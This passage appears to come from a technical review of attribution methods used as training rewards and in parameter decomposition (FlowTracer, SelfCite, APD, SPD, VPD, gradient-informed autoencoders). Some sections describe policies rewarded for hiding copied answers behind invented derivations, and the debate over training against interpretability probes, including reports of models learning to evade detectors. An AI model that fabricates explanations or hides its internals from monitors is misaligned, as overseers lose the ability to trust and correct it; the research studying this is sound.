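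P2T performed about as well as GRPO here, so its success in mathematics may not carry over to tasks without step rewards. The last row is a shuffling control, which the P2T ablations lack. It keeps the same weights but assigns them to the wrong tokens, and the result falls below GRPO. DATC's advantage over GRPO varies with the starting model. For the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 72.8 to 73.7, less than the variation between training runs, but for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 21.6 to 27.1.

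Researchers disagree on whether sensitive tokens deserve more credit. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) gives more weight to tokens whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reduces the credit of the most sensitive tokens, but it measures sensitivity differently, by comparing the likelihood of each token under prompts that present the response as good or bad. About 58% of the shift in likelihood was common to both prompts, so a large shift is often weak evidence of whether the token helped.

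### Credit from attention flow

Attention can supply credit weights without a backward pass. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, treat a response as a network in which influence flows from earlier tokens to later ones. The capacity $W_{ik}$ from token $i$ to token $k$ is the attention that $k$ pays to $i$, averaged over heads in the middle layers. Their method, FlowTracer, first calculates how much influence from each token can reach the answer. This quantity $h$ is 1 for answer tokens, and otherwise

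$$h(i) = \sum_{k>i} W_{ik}\,h(k), \qquad W'_{ik} = \frac{W_{ik}\,h(k)}{h(i)}.$$

Suppose a token has a capacity of 0.6 to a filler word that no later token uses, 0.2 to a reasoning step with $h = 0.5$, and 0.1 to the answer. Then $h(i) = 0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$. The new weight $W'$ is 0 for the filler word, even though it had the largest capacity, and 0.5 for each of the other two. FlowTracer then sends one unit of flow from the question to the answer and measures how much passes through each token.

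This fixes a weakness of attention rollout, which the first token can dominate. Each question token starts with an equal share of the flow and passes on exactly what it receives, so an attention sink at the start of the prompt can't dominate the flow. But like rollout, the method ignores the value vectors and the MLPs.

Dong and colleagues tested the scores by hiding 20% of the tokens from later tokens and letting the policy regenerate the rest. On grade-school mathematics problems, the answer changed in 45.9% of cases when the hidden tokens were high-flow, 29.5% when they were random and 14.9% when they were low-flow. This is causal evidence for the ranking, but hiding a token can disturb the model even if the token carried little information, as with attention sinks. Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks and line breaks.

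During training, the 40% of tokens with the highest flow get 1.5 times the normal credit. The average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 39.4% with GRPO to 43.4%, compared with 41.3% when tokens were chosen by a simpler attention score and 39.6% when they were chosen at random. The extra forward pass added 2% to 5% to training time.

Accuracy fell when Dong and colleagues used the scores as more than a ranking. On Qwen3-4B, it was 37.1% with GRPO, 39.4% with the fixed boost, and 28.7% when each token's credit was proportional to its flow. A few tokens carry most of the flow, so they dominated the updates when credit was proportional. Doubling the credit of the top 40% of tokens also lowered accuracy, to 33.3%. Accuracy was still 38.8% when only punctuation and other structural tokens could receive the boost, so most of the gain does not depend on finding the words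 that carry the reasoning.

### Causal signals as rewards

A developer who cares about one known feature, or one set of sentences, can measure its causal effect with a few interventions per response instead of testing every feature or sentence. This takes little enough compute to make causal signals practical during training.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) studies a reward model that receives a policy's explanation but can't verify whether it is true. In the "Math Book" task, the prompt contains the solution to a problem and an instruction not to use it. The policy earns a high reward if it copies the answer and presents an invented derivation, but a lower one if it discloses the copying. In "BiasQA", the policy must fill in a pronoun without relying on stereotypes about the occupation mentioned.

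The remedy uses one intervention per response. Ferreira and colleagues remove the solution, or replace the occupation with a neutral word, and generate a new answer. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the end of the original response to state that it used the forbidden information, and the reward model scores this longer text. A stricter version adds the sentence only if the original answer was the correct or stereotypical one and the new answer was not. They then use the rewards to choose pairs of better and worse responses, and train the policy to prefer the better ones.

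They call an explanation unfaithful if the answer depended on the forbidden feature and the explanation did not mention it. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. These percentages are based on the majority of 16 sampled answers, with the larger of two reward models.

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 14.1 |
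| Ordinary reward model | 33.9 | 25.0 |
| Admission added when the answer changes | 35.2 | 7.5 |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 32.5 | 11.7 |

Ordinary training made the explanations less faithful on both tasks. The causal signal more than reversed this decline on BiasQA but made little difference on Math Book. One likely reason is that the reward model strongly prefers correct answers, so a response that copies the solution can outrank an honest but wrong one even when an admission of the copying is attached.

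Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward a model for citing the sentences that its statements depend on. Let $C$ be the full set of source sentences, $E$ the cited ones and $r$ the statement. The reward adds the fall in log-probability when the cited sentences are missing to the change when only they remain:

$$\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big] = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

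If the statement's log-probability is −10 with all the sentences, −25 without the cited ones, and −11 with only the cited ones, the reward is 15 − 1 = 14. The full-context term cancels, so each candidate citation needs two scoring passes.

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten candidate citations per statement, kept the best, and trained the model to prefer it over the original. The citation score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 73.8 to 77.9 across five kinds of task. GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement, so the score measures support, which is not quite the same as how much the model relied on that text.

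An exact intervention does not prevent gaming either. The reward correctly measures the effect of removing the cited sentences, but not whether the citation is concise. Citing more sentences tends to raise the reward, because fewer useful ones remain after the removal. Chuang and colleagues therefore capped the length of candidates and padded the shorter, rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length alone would not distinguish the preferred ones. The average citation still grew from 84 to 106 tokens.

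### The dispute over training on internals

So far, attributions have mostly helped a policy solve tasks, while a separate reward scored the responses. The disagreement is sharper when the signal is meant to detect a problem inside the model, such as deception, because people also want to use such signals to check the model after training.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that optimizing against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy, turned this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output and never on the methods they use to inspect how it got there, because such training would teach the model to defeat the inspection. He called breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique". Experiments partly support the worry,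 since some models learned to evade the detectors used in their training.

P2T and Grad2Reward fit this rule better than they might seem to, because they score the policy's text using the internals of a frozen evaluator and never use the policy's own. FlowTracer and the method of Li and colleagues do use the policy's internals, but only to distribute credit.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, accepts that Yudkowsky's argument holds for the usual setup but defends an exception. In his design, one part of the system forms beliefs and learns only from its prediction errors. A reward based on reading those beliefs trains a separate part, which holds the system's values. The reward therefore can't directly train the first part to disguise its beliefs. He thinks human compassion works like this, since people can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is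 suffering. His defense depends on this separation, which ordinary language model training lacks because the same weights hold both what a model knows and what it tends to do.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from a company that develops interpretability tools, makes a different conditional case. It concedes that backpropagating through a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, teaches the model to fool the probe. So it proposes running the probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the result only as a reward. It also suggests using different interpretability techniques for training and testing.

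Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* tests this approach on hallucinations, using probes rather than attributions. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, probes flagged factual claims that were probably false, the policy wrote a correction or retraction, and other probes on a frozen copy of the model graded it. Hallucinations fell by 58% on 999 held-out prompts. Only about 10 percentage points of this came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place. About 35 points came from inserted corrections improving the text that followed, and 12.5 from the corrections themselves. These figures also include the effect of choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections at each point. Even without training, inserting corrections reduced hallucinations in the later text by about 25 points, so much of the 58% reduction comes from the monitoring system.

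The probes worked equally well on the activations of the trained policy, which is the result most relevant to the dispute. After about 360 training steps, the policy had not learned to hide hallucinations from them. However, the setup made honesty fairly easy because a policy can retract a doubtful claim with little penalty. A task that rewards the behavior the probe is meant to detect would be a harder test.

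Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, allows training on some measures of a model's internals if developers hold out another and avoid training on it or anything similar. The held-out measure can then still reveal problems that training has hidden from the others. For attributions, this rules out checking one gradient method with another that fails under the same conditions. Ferreira and colleagues only partly meet this requirement, because they measure unfaithful explanations with the same counterfactual test that produced their training signal. GPT-4o evaluated SelfCite's citations more independently, but it checked whether the sources supported the statements and could not tell which sentences the model had used.

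## Attributions inside a search for a network's components

Researchers can also use attributions to search for the components of a trained network. The network's weights stay frozen, so only the explanation can adapt to errors in the attribution score.

The best example is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simpler pieces. Its first version used gradient attributions to choose the pieces, and a later version replaced the attributions with learned ablations.

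### Splitting the weights

A network can spread one computation over several heads or neurons, and use the same neuron in several computations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) therefore decompose the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one vector $\theta^*$ and looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same dimension that add up to it. Each of these parameter components can span several layers. In their example, one component might store the fact that the sky is blue, and removing it should change the output only on inputs where the network uses this fact.

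For each input $x$, APD works as follows:

1. Run the frozen network and compute the slope of each of its $d$ outputs with respect to every weight.
2. Score each component by gradient times input, applied to weights instead of activations:

$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}.$$

3. Keep the $k$ components with the highest scores, add them together, and run the network with only those weights.
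4. Adjust the components to lower the loss

$$\Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x;\theta^*),\, f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_{c \in \text{top } k} P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_{c \in \text{top } k} \lVert P_c \rVert_p^p.$$

Braun and colleagues call the first term the faithfulness loss. Here "faithfulness" means that the components add up to the network's weights, which is different from an attribution agreeing with what the output depends on. The second term, minimality, requires the selected components to reproduce the network's output, with $D$ measuring the difference. The third, simplicity, uses the singular values of each component's matrices to favor matrices of low rank. (A rank-one matrix reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output.)

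A false split could satisfy the minimality term. Suppose the network is $f(x) = 3x$ and the components are 3, 5 and −5. They add up to 3, and the first alone gives the right output, but nothing in the network corresponds to the other two. The attribution scores prevent this split. At $x = 1$ they are 3, 5 and 5, so selecting the top component keeps a false one and gives the wrong output. More generally, Braun and colleagues want to be able to remove any combination of unused components, fully or partly, without changing the output. Checking every combination is infeasible, so APD relies on the attributions instead.

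If an attribution is wrong, the search trains the wrong component. Suppose the output depends on a saturated unit, so the component that drives that unit scores only 0.005, while an irrelevant component scores 0.01. With $k = 1$, APD keeps the irrelevant component, and the minimality loss trains it to produce the missing output. The slopes come from the frozen network and never change for a given input, so the same error can recur throughout the search.

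The selection step passes no gradient through the scores. Braun and colleagues also tried adding an attribution penalty to the loss, which lets gradients flow through the scores into the components. In early trials this worked less well than selecting the top $k$, but they didn't explore it thoroughly and don't know why.

### What the first version found

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose correct decomposition they thought they knew. One network stores 5 features in 2 dimensions, and a larger version stores 40 in 10. Each feature uses one column of the weight matrix, so the correct decomposition has one component per column. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.996 on average, but were 7% to 11% too short.

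Another network uses 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, one for each input. APD found a component for each function. To test the components causally, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random. The output changed little when the removed half excluded the components for the active inputs, and much more when it included them. Some components also helped compute a second function, and this was more common when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

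The results depended heavily on the settings, especially the loss weights and $k$. APD chooses the highest scores over a whole batch, so $k$ is the average number of components chosen per input and need not be a whole number. In the 50-neuron network, about one input is active at a time. With $k = 1.28$, APD often had to select more components than there were active inputs and split some functions among several components. With $k = 1$, more components combined two functions. Nobody would know the right value in advance for a real model. In the smallest network, APD worked only when Braun and colleagues computed the attributions on the components they were training instead of on the original network, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

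Better attributions are listed among the improvements APD needs, because gradients become unreliable where a softmax saturates. The suggested alternatives are integrated gradients or learned masks.

APD also needs a lot of compute and memory. Step 1 takes one backward pass per output, or 100 passes for the network with 100 functions. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 50,000 passes for a single prediction, though Braun and colleagues think random sampling might reduce this to one pass. Each component can take as much memory as the network itself.

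### Learning what can be removed

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) drop the gradient attributions. They argue that such scores often approximate causal importance poorly and sometimes fail randomization tests. Their method, SPD, trains a predictor of how far each piece can be ablated and tests its predictions by ablating pieces at random.

SPD splits every weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For each one, a very small network predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask

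$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform on } [0,1].$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays intact. One with an importance of 0.4 keeps between 40% and 100% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can keep any amount. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weights}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random, one matrix}} + \beta_3 \sum_c |g_c(x)|^p.$$

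The first term again makes the pieces add up to the original weights. The second measures how much the output changes when random masks apply to every matrix at once. The third measures the same change with only one matrix masked at a time, which is less noisy. The last term pushes the importances toward zero, since otherwise the predictor could set them all to 1 and never ablate anything.

This loss rejects the false split of $3x$ without using attributions. If the importances are 1, 0 and 0, the output at $x = 1$ is $3 + 5(r_2 - r_3)$, which is rarely close to 3 and has an average squared error of about 4.2.

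A learned importance can still differ from the effect of removing one piece. Suppose either of two pieces is enough to produce the output, as with backup heads. Importances of 1 and 0 give a low loss, because the output is right whatever happens to the second piece, and importances of 0 and 1 would give an equally low one. The search finds a set of pieces that is enough to produce the output, so it can give a low importance to a working backup.

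#### Results on the same networks

The table compares the two methods. "Direction" is the average cosine similarity between the recovered columns and the true ones, and "length" is the average ratio of their lengths, so 1 is perfect for both.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | direction 0.998, length 0.893 | direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | direction 0.996, length 0.935 | direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
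| The same two networks with an added identity matrix | failed | recovered the expected pieces |
| 100 functions, one layer | 40,000 training steps | 30,000 training steps |
| 100 functions, two layers | 10,000 training steps | 50,000 training steps |
| 102 functions, three layers | struggled | succeeded, converging after about 70,000 steps |

SPD needs far less memory than APD, though it doesn't always need fewer training steps. In the one-layer network with 100 functions, the two decomposed matrices contain 100,000 weights. APD started with 130 components, which take about 13 million numbers at full rank. SPD used 100 rank-one pieces per matrix, which take 210,000 numbers, plus about 10,000 for the importance predictors. APD also runs a backward pass for each output, which SPD replaces with a few masked forward passes. SPD's results on the multi-layer networks varied with the random seed.

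The two methods give different results for the matrix that carries the neurons' output back to the residual stream. APD split it into about 100 components, one for each function. SPD split it into 50 rank-one pieces that are nearly always important together, which implies that the whole matrix is a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues had been unsure which result to expect. They now favor SPD's, partly because it reproduces the network's computation more cleanly, but that is weaker evidence than a match with a known answer.

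#### Which change helped

These results don't isolate the effect of dropping gradient attributions, because SPD changed several other things at the same time. It removes the need to choose $k$. It trains every piece on nearly every input, whereas APD trained only the selected ones to reproduce the output. It also drops the simplicity penalty, which tended to shrink the components. Bushnaq and colleagues list these changes, along with avoiding inaccurate gradients, as likely reasons for SPD's robustness, but they don't test them separately.

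Some of the evidence suggests that gradients were a minor problem in these networks. Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's split of the output matrix on a badly chosen $k$. Braun and colleagues also tried restricting APD's components to rank one in each layer of the two-layer network, while keeping the gradient attributions and the top-$k$ selection. The components then stopped combining two functions, and few functions were still split among several components. These small networks have no attention, so results from them don't show how well the search works with a saturated softmax.

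### Adversarial ablations in a language model

Random ablations can miss the combinations that do the most damage. Suppose SPD marks 200 pieces as unimportant, and half of them add 0.1 to a logit while the other half subtract 0.1. Under random masks their contributions mostly cancel, so the logit typically moves by about 0.4. Keeping all the positive pieces and removing all the negative ones would move it by 10.

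Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore search for harmful masks during training. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses gradient ascent to find masks that change the output as much as possible. The masks must respect the predicted importances, so the search can't touch a piece with an importance of 1. Each step of gradient ascent adds a forward and a backward pass, so this takes more compute than drawing masks at random. The full loss is

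$$\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The frequency term penalizes pieces that are important on many inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues added it because even a rank-one piece can combine two unrelated jobs. Some pieces appeared to do one job when the activation pointed along their reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. The remainder is the part of the weights that the pieces don't reproduce. VPD treats this remainder as an extra component that should always be removable, and the last term keeps it small.

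The test model for VPD was a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token position. Across four limits on the number of pieces, the largest eight times the smallest, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count. VPD therefore doesn't keep producing narrower pieces when the limit is raised, as methods that decompose activations are known to do.

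The masked pieces reproduce the model only approximately. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71, compared with 2.72 with all the pieces intact, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.99 when each piece's mask equals its importance. These last two gaps are substantial in terms of training compute, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training compute and 2.99 after 9%.

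Adversarial masks do much more damage. After 20 steps of gradient ascent, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, but it's unclear how many steps a good decomposition should survive.

#### Six parts or 150

A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the ablations, because the pieces were already fixed and only their importances could change. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest pieces that still give this prediction, using different ablations. The table shows the probability of "her" under each kind of mask.

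| Ablations used in the search | Pieces kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six-piece explanation is easy to read. Some pieces carry information about women from "princess" to the next position, and others respond to the verb "lost". But the explanation gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which is a warning sign. It omits both the pathways that favor other words and whatever normally suppresses those pathways. Adversarial masks can restore the pathways without the suppression, which makes the prediction collapse. Random masks, the main test in SPD, don't reveal this problem.

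On another prompt, only the adversarial test agreed with an intervention on the original model. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The explanation found with adversarial masks included several pieces of the second attention layer (layer 1, counting from zero). Removing the pieces that write this layer's output at the last position lowered the probability to 0.015 in the original model. In the explanation, removing them lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masks but left it near 1 in the easier test, where the importances served as masks.

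The 150-piece explanation may still be incomplete. The search used only four steps of gradient ascent at a time, and the decomposition as a whole fails under longer attacks.

#### Gradients for drawing connections

In VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to draw the connections between the pieces they keep, but not to decide which pieces matter. The strength of a connection is the gradient of the later piece's activation with respect to the earlier one's, multiplied by the earlier piece's activation and importance. They block the gradient from passing through any other piece, so the strength covers only the direct effect.

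They acknowledge that saturated attention can distort these scores. A distorted score can make an arrow misleading, but it no longer changes the pieces themselves. Researchers can also check an arrow by ablation. In the princess example, the piece most strongly connected to "her" is in the last attention layer, and removing it from the original model changed the top prediction to "his".

### Gradients that choose features

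Sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation $x$ as a few active features, pose a similar selection problem. A common version keeps the $k$ features with the largest values $z_i$. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) point out that a feature with a small value can still have a large effect on the output. In GPT-2, equally large changes to an activation differed by up to a factor of 1,000 in their effect on the prediction loss, depending on their direction. The gradient predicted the effect much better than the size of the change did, especially for small changes in later layers.

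Their gradient-informed autoencoders (g-SAEs) therefore keep the $k$ features with the highest

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,\big|d_i \cdot \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big|,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction loss. The second part estimates the size of the effect of switching the feature off. With their setting of $\beta = 100{,}000$, a feature with a value of 5 and a slope of 0.00001 scores 10, while a feature with a value of 1 and a slope of 0.0002 scores 21. The smaller feature wins because the prediction is more sensitive to it.

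The gradient affects only which features the autoencoder keeps. The training loss is still the error in reconstructing the activation. Olmo and colleagues found that putting these gradients into the loss tended to be unstable and take a lot of compute. Similarly, penalizing attributions worked less well for APD.

Olmo and colleagues trained the autoencoders on about 14 million tokens, using one layer of GPT-2 small. For the same number of active features, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary top-$k$ autoencoders. When the reconstructions were put back into the model, g-SAEs raised its prediction loss slightly less than the top-$k$ versions did. With 32 active features, 34% of a g-SAE's features were "dead" (inactive for five batches in a row), compared with 43% for the top-$k$ version and 29% for autoencoders trained to match the model's final output.

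The largest gain was in steering. Olmo and colleagues added a feature's direction to the activation and measured the change in the probabilities of the words that the direction points to in the unembedding. The average increase was more than five times as large for g-SAE features as for top-$k$ features, and unrelated words gained less. The strongest features had similar effects in both kinds of autoencoder, but the average was higher for g-SAEs because they had fewer features with almost no effect.

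Both the steering test and the added prediction loss are measured by running the altered model, so they don't depend on the gradient estimate being right. But the lower prediction loss has another possible explanation. The gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ depends on the actual next token, so a g-SAE that uses the same selection rule at test time has some information about that token. The steering test avoids this problem because it uses the feature directions without the selection rule.

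Gradient errors probably do less harm in a g-SAE than in APD. A g-SAE scores each feature by its value as well as its gradient, so a strongly active feature can be selected even when its gradient is close to zero. The g-SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, which are known exactly, and the goal is a better set of features on average. APD has to find particular pieces that add up to the weights, and a wrong selection trains one piece to perform another piece's computation.

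A direct test would keep the same rank-one pieces and change only the selection rule, comparing plain gradients, integrated gradients and learned importances in a network with attention. Neither of the 2025 papers on parameter decomposition includes this comparison, so it is unclear whether APD needed learned ablations or only a more accurate attribution.
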